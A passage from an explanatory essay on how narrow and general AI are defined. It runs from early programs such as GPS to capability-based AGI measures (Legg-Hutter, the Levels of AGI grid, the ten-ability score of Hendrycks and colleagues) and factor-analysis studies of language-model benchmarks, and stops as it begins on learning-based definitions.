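# Narrow and general AI: definitions by capability and definitions by who does the adapting

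## How AI came to be called narrow or general

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that works on one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or diagnosing infections. General AI, which most people now call artificial general intelligence or AGI, is not limited in this way. Writers draw the line between the two in different places because they disagree about what makes a system narrow. Some count the tasks a system performs and grade how well it performs them. Others care more about whether it can learn a task it has never encountered, or about whether the system or its engineers do the work when the task changes. These concerns are all older than the terms "narrow AI" and "general AI".

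### The wish for a general program

In June 1959 Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology presented the General Problem Solver (GPS), named for the generality they were aiming for. Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, had proved theorems in symbolic logic using rules of thumb closely tied to that subject. *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) describes GPS as keeping its rules of thumb separate from any subject. GPS represented problems in terms of objects and operators that turn one object into another. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves; in logic, the objects are formulas and the operators are rules of inference.

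The main rule of thumb was means-ends analysis. The program compares the current object with the goal object, finds a difference, and looks for an operator that affects that kind of difference. If the operator can't be applied yet, making it applicable becomes a new, smaller problem. The paper's example is a parent who has to get a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car changes distance, but the car needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries, so the parent ends up looking for a telephone to call the shop.

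In one worked example, GPS had to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It found R on the wrong side and swapped the two halves. It then found an "if-then" where the goal had an "or", and applied the rule that converts one into the other. That left P and Q in the wrong order, so it swapped them to finish the proof. GPS could use the same methods to prove a trigonometric identity, (tan + cot) sin cos = 1, which took 33 goals and subgoals.

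Newell and colleagues called GPS "general" because of this separation of method from subject matter. They also acknowledged what it left for people to do. Before GPS could do any logic, somebody had to give it twelve operators, six kinds of difference, a ranking of those differences by importance, and a table of which operator affects which difference. (They thought it would not be hard to have GPS work out the table itself.) Trigonometry needed its own objects and operators, so GPS could work on more than one subject only because a person had prepared it for each one.

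John McCarthy, another founder of the field, titled his 1971 Turing Award lecture "Generality in Artificial Intelligence" but could not write it up to his satisfaction. He tried again fifteen years later, and in the resulting essay, also titled *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, he judged the problem of generality "almost as unsolved as ever". He credited GPS as the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the particular domain. But he thought it had failed as a general problem solver, because problems do not generally come as expressions to be transformed, and most of the knowledge people use to solve them does not reduce to rules for transforming expressions.

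The first symptom of the trouble McCarthy described was that a small addition to the idea of a program often forced its programmers to rewrite it completely, starting with the data structures. The second was that nobody knew how to build a store of common-sense facts that any program could consult. The expert systems of the time, which applied a specialist's rules to a specialist's problem, showed both. MYCIN had many rules for inferring which bacterium was causing an illness from symptoms and laboratory results, but its notation could not express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body. A programmer or "knowledge engineer" supplied the rules, and McCarthy observed that in most of these systems no rule could arise from anything the system itself did.

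Researchers had tried the alternative, a program that improves itself, with very little success. McCarthy recalled a scheme of Friedberg's that represented behaviour as a computer program, changed the program at random and tested the result. Any behaviour can be written as a program, so the representation was fully general, but the scheme learned only how to move a single bit from one memory cell to another. McCarthy thought it learned so little because a small change in behaviour seldom corresponds to a small change in program text, so random edits almost never produce a useful variation.

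McCarthy hoped to achieve generality through logic. If a system stores facts as plain statements, independent of any use, it can apply the same fact to many tasks. But general facts were also hard to state. An axiom that birds can fly needs exceptions for penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet in concrete, and a determined critic can always think of another. Later forms of logic helped by letting a program assume that nothing abnormal is going on unless its facts imply otherwise, but McCarthy still found the general database elusive. He concluded that there is no most general context in which to state a fact.

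### Where the names came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about war by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud feared that self-replicating molecular factories would set off arms races that no state could safely stay out of, and he thought advanced AI might have much the same effect even if the factories never worked. He set three conditions for such AI. It must be at least as complex and as fast as a human brain, it must be able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and it must be usable in almost any industrial or military task that would otherwise need a human mind, such as managing a mine or planning a battle. Gubrud cared about whether the systems could replace people in these tasks, and he wrote that they need not be "conscious" or resemble a brain.

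Hardly anyone seems to have picked up the phrase from Gubrud. It spread from a second coining, which Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011). In about 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI with broad abilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel knew the title would annoy people because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense, as he said in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but used it anyway. He didn't learn of Gubrud's paper until some years later, when someone pointed him to it.

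*Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) appeared in print at the end of November 2006 with a copyright date of 2007, although Goertzel dates it to 2005.

"Narrow AI" has a hazier origin. Goertzel (2007) believed that he had taken the term from Ray Kurzweil, who used it as the opposite of "strong AI" to describe systems that equal or exceed human intelligence at specific tasks. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the 2007 book, Pennachin and Goertzel applied the label to the vast bulk of the field, meaning work on programs that show intelligence in one specialised area. Their examples of such areas include chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebraic calculation and mathematical theorem-proving. The last two are close to what GPS did in 1959, when such work was described as general.

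The new vocabulary came with a criticism of AI research. Goertzel and Pennachin quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the pioneers of AI, who had lamented in 2000 that the field had only "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Some years later, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson wrote in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?* that the founders wanted to build a mind, but the work proved hard and the mainstream retreated to goals that looked manageable. They presented AGI as a return to the original aim of building general-purpose "minds" instead of special-purpose "tools". All of these people were arguing for their own research programme, and a historian of AI might judge the specialists less harshly. Wang and colleagues granted that many AI programs had overtaken people in speed, capacity and accuracy, but found them lacking in adaptivity, creativity, flexibility and robustness.

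By 2012 the advocates had a compact description of their subject. Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of another volume on AGI, described research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, free of restriction to any narrow collection of problems, and "including the ability to broadly generalize to fundamentally new areas". That sentence holds two requirements. One concerns how much ground a system covers, the other what happens when it steps off that ground, and a system could meet the first far better than the second. (Goertzel would later offer yet another criterion for narrowness, the amount of human reprogramming a system needs when its context changes.)

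Goertzel, the chief promoter of the word "general", had doubts about it himself. He wrote that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, since every actual system handles some kinds of problem better than others. He thought generality came in degrees, and by then he had proposed a formal measure of it. Calling a system "general" without qualification can therefore only mean that it is general enough for some purpose, or more general than something else.

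### Weak and strong AI

Many people use "weak AI" for narrow AI and "strong AI" for general AI. This causes confusion because the philosopher John Searle had already given the terms other meanings. In 1980, he defined strong AI as the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind and understands things, and weak AI as the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. He drew the distinction to attack the strong thesis.

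Searle's distinction concerns whether anything happening inside a machine counts as thought, not how many things the machine can do. A system that could do any office job while understanding nothing would be general but would not be strong AI. A machine with the inner life of a mouse would have a mind of sorts but could do very little. Gubrud's 1997 definition makes the separation explicit by requiring general knowledge but not consciousness.

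This was one of two reasons Goertzel and Pennachin decided against "strong AI", which Kurzweil was then using for roughly what they had in mind. The other was that the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", and it seemed insulting to call existing systems weak when one of them was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer and "a rather strong chess player".

### How a language model comes by a skill

GPS and MYCIN used knowledge that people had written down as rules. Present-day systems mostly get theirs through training, so it has become harder to ask precisely what a system can do by itself.

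A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text to follow it. Its output depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage in setting them. The model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and after each batch the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. No one needs to have a particular use in mind at this stage.

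Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular use. A firm that wants help with contracts might train a model on contracts and on good answers to questions about them. This makes further lasting changes to the model's weights, usually with far less material than pretraining took.

Through in-context learning, a model picks up a task from its prompt (the text it is given) or from what happens during an interaction, without any change to its weights. A model shown three dates rewritten in an unusual format will usually rewrite a fourth the same way, although no one has trained it on that format. It stops doing so when the examples are removed from the prompt.

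The harness is the software around the model. A bare model only turns text into text, so the harness has to present the task, supply the standing instructions, run a calculator or a web search when the model's output calls for one, and store notes that the model can read later. When people say "the AI" did something, they often mean the model and harness together.

### One board game, learned in four ways

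Suppose a designer has just finished a new two-player game, played with stones on a seven-by-seven board, and has shown the rules to very few people. No text about the game existed when a language model was pretrained. The model now has to play the game, and it can come to play it well in any of four ways.

On the program route, an engineer studies the rules, writes an ordinary game program that searches ahead through the possible moves, and adds it to the harness as a tool. At each turn, the model calls the program and passes on the move it returns.

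With fine-tuning, an engineer generates several thousand games and trains the model on them. The model then plays without any tool, because what it needs is now in its weights.

Adapting the model through a prompt requires no engineer. A user types in the rules of the game and a page of advice, such as to hold the centre and avoid splitting stones into small groups. The model then plays accordingly, without any change to its weights.

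On the play route, the model gets no rules and no advice. The harness shows it the board, accepts or refuses each move, and reports who has won. The model makes illegal moves and loses games, and it works out from the record which moves are allowed, what counts as winning, and how to win.

Now let all four versions play a hundred games against the same opponent, and let each of them win seventy. Someone who saw only the results would have no means of telling the four apart. The finished skill is equal, and yet most people feel that the four cases differ in some way that matters to whether the system is narrow or general. Three questions pull that feeling apart:

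- What can the system do?
- Can it learn to do what it cannot yet do?
- Who did the work that gave it the new skill?

None of them is as easy as it looks. The hundred games are evidence of what the system can do only if we have decided whether the engineer's program is part of the system. A user who writes a page of strategy has supplied some of the skill, and it is hard to measure how much. Even when the system learns by playing, people chose the pretraining documents and built the harness that keeps score. If the designer changes one rule next week so that the player who used to win now loses, someone or something will have to update each of the four versions.

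## Definitions by what a system can do and how widely

A capability definition classifies a system by the range of tasks it can perform and how well it performs them. Under this definition, all four versions of the language model get the same rating on the new board game, regardless of how each acquired its skill.

These definitions are attractive mainly because outsiders can check a system's performance without knowing how it acquired its abilities. Developers often do not disclose how their systems work internally, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) points out, but anyone with access can give a system a task and look at the result. The paper, written at Google DeepMind, describes abilities by what a system accomplishes and takes no position on the mechanism.

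Performance also determines how a system affects other people. A translator who loses a client to a machine loses the same income whether the machine learned from millions of documents or follows hand-written rules. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use "cyberwarfare AI" to mean a system that can design and carry out sophisticated attacks on power grids or financial systems, and they note that such a system could arrive before or after general AI. The operator of a power grid needs to know whether a system can mount such an attack, because the attack would cause the same blackout however the system was trained. The system's training history may still help in guessing what else it can do.

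Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as specialised systems master tasks that people once thought required human intellect. Defining AGI in advance as a level of performance on named tasks makes it harder to change the standard later without anyone noticing.

That still leaves open which tasks count and how well a system must do them. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject capability definitions but usefully distinguish four possible scopes for them: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do.

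### Every computable environment

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", took the widest of these scopes. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter published a formal measure that they called universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues quote the informal version, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version fits on one line:

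Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

The symbol π stands for the agent, which is whatever chooses the actions. It could be a person, a program, or a model together with its harness. An environment μ is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a chess opponent. "Computable" means a computer program could in principle generate the environment's responses, including any randomness in them. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled to be at most 1.

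K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment that needs a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs a 20-bit program. The sum covers infinitely many environments, so the weights must shrink fast enough to keep it finite. Legg and Hutter make them shrink with complexity because of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

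Legg and Hutter's sum includes only rewards, so theirs is a capability definition. Their formula never mentions learning, but an agent cannot score well without it, because nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. Suppose two environments each offer a left and a right button for a hundred rounds. In one, only the left button gives a reward, 0.01 points per press. In the other, only the right button does. An agent that always presses left scores 1 point in the first environment and 0 in the second. An agent that presses left once, then switches permanently to the right if it gets no reward, scores 1 and 0.99. No fixed habit does well across the full range of environments, so the agent has to use its early rounds as evidence about which one it is in.

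Using the measure is another matter. No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly, and the weights also depend on the programming language in which one measures program length. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that practical challenges stood between their measure and a usable test. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and call the definition infeasible, since no agent with finite resources could be strong in all computable environments. That would be decisive if Υ had a pass mark. But it only ranks agents, and one agent can rank above another while doing badly almost everywhere. (They also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which concerns averages that count all problems equally, as Legg and Hutter's sum does not.)

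A more serious problem here is that the measure is not tied to human affairs. It gives the largest individual weights to very short programs that nobody would care about, and no value of Υ marks where AI stops being narrow.

### Grading depth and breadth

*Position: Levels of AGI* (2024), which Legg wrote with Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and others, grades systems on a scale of performance and a scale of generality. Performance means depth, or how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality means breadth, "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". The scheme works somewhat like the standard levels of driving automation, a comparison that *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) draws in its survey of definitions.

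There are six levels of performance, starting with Level 0, which is no AI. "Emerging" systems equal or somewhat surpass an unskilled human. "Competent" systems reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" systems at least the 90th, and "Virtuoso" systems at least the 99th. "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone.

Each level has a narrow and a general column. As reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), the narrow column covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and the general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". AlphaGo, which beat the best human go players, is at the Virtuoso level in the narrow column. The general systems of about 2024 reached only the Emerging level.

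Learning is also on this list of things a system has to be able to do, and Morris and colleagues included it deliberately. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists the six principles behind the grid, and one is to consider metacognitive tasks as well as cognitive ones. Others are to judge capabilities rather than processes, to judge potential rather than deployment, and to mark out a path rather than a single endpoint. Judging potential means that a system that could do a job counts as able to do it even if no employer uses it.

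Breadth is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a performance threshold, so it changes when the threshold does. For example, a system might attempt a hundred kinds of office task, beat the median skilled adult on eighty of them, and reach the top tenth on fifteen. It would be fairly general at the Competent level but rather narrow at the Expert level. A claim that a system is general is therefore incomplete unless it names the level.

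Two columns also group very different systems together. A program that plays only go and a program that plays forty board games both fall in the narrow column, as would a system that handled every task in accountancy and nothing else. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* adds a "Broad" column between the two, for diverse and complex tasks across several domains. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade the generality of systems that act in the world in a series of levels.

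A regulator would probably find a graded scale more useful than a simple split between narrow and general, because a scale can show a system's growth long before anyone would call the system general. But someone still has to set the threshold for how well a system must do a task before the task counts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel caution against reading too much into generality alone, because a technology must also improve over time, spread through the economy and give rise to complementary innovations to change a whole society.

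### Work that people pay for

The best-known definition of AGI is in OpenAI's charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldfeder and colleagues trace the idea to Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who proposed in 2005, before OpenAI existed, that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs for which people get paid.

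The charter's definition is appealing because it takes its tasks from the work people are already paid to do, so nobody has to settle what reasoning is or how many kinds of memory there are. It also directly addresses the effect that most people worry about. It is stricter than the grid of Morris and colleagues. It does not exempt physical work, so a system that cannot do jobs such as fixing a boiler has to make up for them in other kinds of work. It also requires a system to be "highly autonomous", which excludes one that does excellent work only while a person supervises each step.

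It is much less clear how to tell whether a system has met the definition. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages paid, and each would give a different answer. "Outperform humans" could mean outperforming the average worker or the best one. Goldfeder and colleagues call the definition impossible to assess, because an evaluator would have to test systems against an ever-growing set of tasks. The set of economically valuable work also changes as machines improve. When a machine can do a job for almost nothing, people stop paying much for that job, and the work that remains valuable is disproportionately work machines cannot do. A system could therefore take over a great deal of the economy and still not meet the definition.

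Hendrycks and colleagues raise a different objection to economic tests, which is that the iPhone has generated billions in economic value without being generally intelligent. This is a good argument against defining AGI by the money it makes. It doesn't work against the definition in OpenAI's charter, because an iPhone does not outperform people at most of their work.

Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* considers a similar standard, that employers would prefer to hire an AI over a human for almost any job, and says that AI has clearly not reached it. Some people reply that the raw intelligence is already there and only needs the right scaffolding (another name for the harness). Todd doubts this because some of the gaps look to him like gaps in raw skill. He also thinks that building the scaffolding is a large part of the challenge, so even if the raw intelligence were there, we wouldn't have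 AGI until someone had built the scaffolding.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and his interviewer would probably not agree on the month or even the year it arrived. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes the interview.

### Ten abilities and a percentage

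Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure AGI numerically. They define it as AI that is at least as versatile and skilled at mental tasks as a well-educated adult. To turn this definition into tests, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on test scores. The model is a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

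*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces how a list of human abilities was adapted for machines. One standard version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and derived ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth ten points, and they count a system as AGI only if it scores the full hundred.

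| Ability | A typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe how the Cold War ended | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
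| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user explained days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the same shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text or react to a signal quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Systems earn points by reaching set cut-offs on specific tests. Induction, which is worth four points within on-the-spot reasoning, is tested with two private sets of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which a test-taker works out which figure completes a pattern. The puzzles are presented once in words and once as pictures. For each form, a system gets no points if it scores below the human median, one point if it scores between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and two if it scores at or above the 90th. GPT-5 earned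 two of the four points.

The part of the battery that bears most directly on learning is long-term memory storage. The tester first teaches the system something, such as the names and hobbies of several invented people, an arbitrary cipher, or a user's wish that every formal email end in a certain way. The system then does other work, typically 48 hours' or a week's worth. The tester then asks for the material in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off. In the original session, a model could look back at the earlier text, and the test would measure working memory instead. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on every part of the long-term memory storage tests.

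One more point depends on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, learns only whether each choice was right or wrong, and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. A system gets the point if it makes fewer than fifteen errors. This point and the ten for memory storage are the ones, out of a hundred, that depend most directly on learning something new and keeping or revising it. GPT-5 earned none of these eleven points.

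This makes learning essential for AGI but only a small part of the total score. Only a score of 100% counts as AGI, so a system that forgets everything overnight can never qualify. However, a lower total can hide the defect almost completely. The authors acknowledge that a system could score 90% with nothing for memory storage, and say it would suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'" that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total.

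Hendrycks and colleagues are also strict about substitutes for missing memory, such as giving a model very long prompts or letting it search an outside store of documents. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think that they create a brittle illusion of generality. This is a reasonable engineering worry, since long prompts are expensive and do not scale to weeks of accumulated experience, but it fits poorly in a definition based on capability. If an assistant saves a note about the cipher on Tuesday and uses it on Thursday, its user will say that it can remember ciphers, and one can deny this only by looking at how the system does it.

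Hendrycks and colleagues list other limits. The examples are in English, and the knowledge questions are selective. People grade the systems by hand, so two graders could arrive at different totals. Equal weighting is also one of many options. On-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts people's results on other mental tests, which would be a reason to give it extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues don't, because the correlation may not hold for AI systems, and they describe the equal weighting as agnosticism.

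In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model* took its figures for a frontier model from the same table. The 57% therefore describes a 2025 system and should not be taken to describe later ones, whose profiles may be quite different.

What later authors have done is recalculate. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets brilliance in one area pay for total failure in another. His alternative is a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

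average(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here each s is a system's score, out of 100, for one ability. With p at 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores drag the result down more and more, and as p approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. Fourati computes the result for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the mean of all of them. On this measure GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (His starting figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the one in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper.)

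The direction of the correction seems right, but the exact numbers are less reliable. If any of the ten scores is zero, the geometric mean is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, so his 16% for GPT-5 at p = 0 depends on the number he chose. A smaller one would have lowered both the 16% and the 24%.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a group that again includes Legg and Morris, make a different complaint, that earlier attempts cover human cognition incompletely and lack robust comparisons with people. Their list also has ten entries: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Learning has its own entry in this list, defined as the ability to acquire new knowledge, skills or understanding through experience, study or instruction.

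They propose giving AI systems and people the same tasks, instructions and access to tools. The tasks should be private, so that the answers don't appear in any system's training data, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. The results would show the share of the human sample that each system beats on each of the ten faculties. They expect a system that scores above the human median on all ten to do well in many real settings, and think one that scores below it on even one is likely to struggle in some.

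Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical systems and don't score any real ones. They also say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The learning part of the profile is therefore among the hardest to fill in.

Their human sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas Morris and colleagues compare systems with skilled adults, and Hendrycks and colleagues with a well-educated adult. The choice of comparison group affects which systems meet the definition. For example, a system that drafts a will better than half of all adults with at least that level of education may still be worse at it than nearly every solicitor.

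### Claims that general AI is here

Some writers think that the systems of 2026 are already general AI. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* that AI has reached human-level intelligence. They judged it by the standard people apply to each other, which doesn't require anyone to be perfect, or an expert in every field, to count as generally intelligent.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that language alone is not enough. They cite a test suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine enters a kitchen it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. Morris and colleagues include only non-physical tasks in their general column, and Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills, so a machine can fail this test and still be general under either definition. The test also concerns adaptation, and that part of the reply is harder to set aside. Goldfeder and colleagues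 chose an unfamiliar kitchen because people adapt well to places they do not know, and a system might lack that ability in software too.

The ten-part score leads to a more specific objection. If an AI has to match a well-educated adult in all ten abilities, then a system that cannot retain what it learns from one day to the next does not yet qualify, however well it scores in mathematics. A defender of Chen and colleagues could answer that people with severe amnesia are still intelligent. That seems true, and it suggests that "generally intelligent" and "as versatile as a healthy adult" are different standards. Todd prefers describing AI as superhuman in some respects and subhuman in others to deciding whether a particular model is an AGI, and finds that label helpful only if it brings out something important.

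People who argue publicly about whether AGI has arrived rarely choose a standard. On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" in reference to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". In a blog post, *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester agreed with Marcus about Huang but also criticized Marcus. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but he moved the discussion to ten requirements from a bet of his, several of which looked to Forrester more like tests of superintelligence. Forrester's complaint has some force, because a performance standard settles an argument only if people keep to it after the results come in.

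### Whether a breadth score is more than a list

A breadth score adds up a system's results on tasks that somebody chose. Choosing different tasks or weights changes the score, and adding up the results doesn't show that the total measures a real property. Goldfeder and colleagues make this objection to every definition based on performance. They say there is no obvious way to apply such a definition except by testing a system on everything.

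Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, distinguishes tasks, which are measuring instruments, from abilities, which are constructs that researchers infer from the measurements. The question is whether the scores reflect an underlying ability, as the readings of several thermometers reflect a patient's temperature.

In humans, combined scores on varied mental tests carry information about things that were not on the tests. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). He proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, or general intelligence, which typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Estimates of *g* from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and *g* predicts job performance, schooling and health.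 Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a real cause inside the head or only a convenient summary of abilities that overlap and reinforce each other.

Researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models. In the largest study that Krakauer discusses, Ilić and Gignac (2024) treated 591 models as if they were people sitting a test. They grouped scores on 12 benchmarks into four broad abilities and used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a proposed structure fits the correlations in the data. A single general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor "achievement" because it resembled crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and skill), and they found little evidence of fluid intelligence (the ability to handle new problems).

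Krakauer's own data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025, with 58% of the scores missing. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.82. He then analysed the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the five scores that best captures the differences between models, accounted for 90% of the variance.

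That is far above the human figure, but it doesn't show that language models have more general intelligence than people. Two of the five benchmarks are mathematics tests and, more importantly, the models come from different years. If a researcher gave reading tests to children aged five to fifteen and measured their feet, the results would correlate strongly, because older children read better and have bigger feet. Similarly, Krakauer points out that later models are better than early ones at everything. His general score rises steadily with release date.

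Krakauer tries to deal with this by splitting the models into periods and analysing four benchmarks within each. From March 2023 to March 2024, with eight models, the leading component explained 92% of the variance. From April to September 2024, with seven models, it explained 80%. After September 2024, once models that reason at length before answering had arrived, it explained 64%, and the average correlation between benchmarks had fallen to 0.43, from 0.90 in the first of these periods. Krakauer reads this as specialisation developing beneath the general factor.

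The last figure is based on only four models. Four models allow at most three components, so the first must account for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are. Krakauer treats the results as descriptive and says that four models cannot confirm a second factor. The fall is suggestive, but a few more models could easily change it.

Time is also only one possible common cause. Nearly all these models trained on overlapping text from the internet. If that text contains plenty of algebra, code and biology, a model that absorbs more of it will improve on all three at once, even without any general ability to reason. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac, along with another study, as finding that many capabilities are highly correlated with the amount of computing power used in pretraining. Laboratories also work to raise their scores on the major benchmarks. Each of these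 factors would produce positive correlations among scores on different benchmarks. Separating them from a shared ability would require models of similar size and date that learned from very different material, and the existing samples contain few if any.

The distinction matters when somebody uses a profile to predict results on a new task. A high score should predict good results on tasks unlike any in training if the common factor reflects a shared ability, but only on tasks the training text covers if it reflects shared text. The correlations among familiar benchmarks look much the same in both cases.

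Fourati compares his stricter totals with results on tests outside the ten-part battery and finds them closer than the ordinary averages. GPT-4's stricter total of 7% is near its score of about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. GPT-5's stricter total of 24% is closer than its ordinary average of 58% to what versions of the model scored on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. This is only weak evidence that the totals predict performance, because two models are too few to establish a relationship. The percentages also measure different things, since one is an average over ten abilities and the others are shares of problems solved, so they need not match even if the profile predicted perfectly. A proper check would fix the profiles of many models in advance, then test whether they predict how the models rank on tasks not used to build the profiles.

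Burnell and colleagues say that anyone who deploys a system for a particular job should still test it on that job from start to finish, even if they have its cognitive profile. They see the profile as a way to explain any failures.

Factor studies also miss any ability on which every model gets the same score, because a test whose scores don't vary cannot correlate with other tests. Krakauer notes that benchmarks models have nearly solved drop out of the analysis for this reason. The same is true of tests on which every model scores zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so if other models of the time did too, the ability to retain new lessons could not have shown up in any common factor, however much it matters to whether a system is general.

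## Definitions by how well a system learns new tasks

A learning definition classifies a system by how well it learns new skills. People who favour such definitions consider the skills a system already has weak evidence of generality, because engineers can add each skill separately.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) illustrate the idea with two animals in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but the bee doesn't build dams and the beaver can't learn to build a hive. A human who watches them can learn to do both. They thought the AI of their day was more like the bee and the beaver. Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion but could not play checkers.

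If a robot's makers programmed it to build hives and later added a program for building dams, a capability definition would rate it as broader than a bee or a beaver. But those programs wouldn't help it build a bridge, so its makers would have to write a third. People can take on new tasks without anyone reprogramming them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that humans have walked on the Moon, although none of their ancestors had to cope with a vacuum.

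The contrast is overstated, since bees also learn, for example, which flowers to visit. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also call it debatable whether human intelligence is truly general, and claim only that it applies much more widely than that of other animals. They don't offer a way to measure the difference.

### Too little knowledge and too little time

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University and an early advocate of AGI research, has used the same definition of intelligence since 1995. His paper *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines it as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with "insufficient knowledge and resources".

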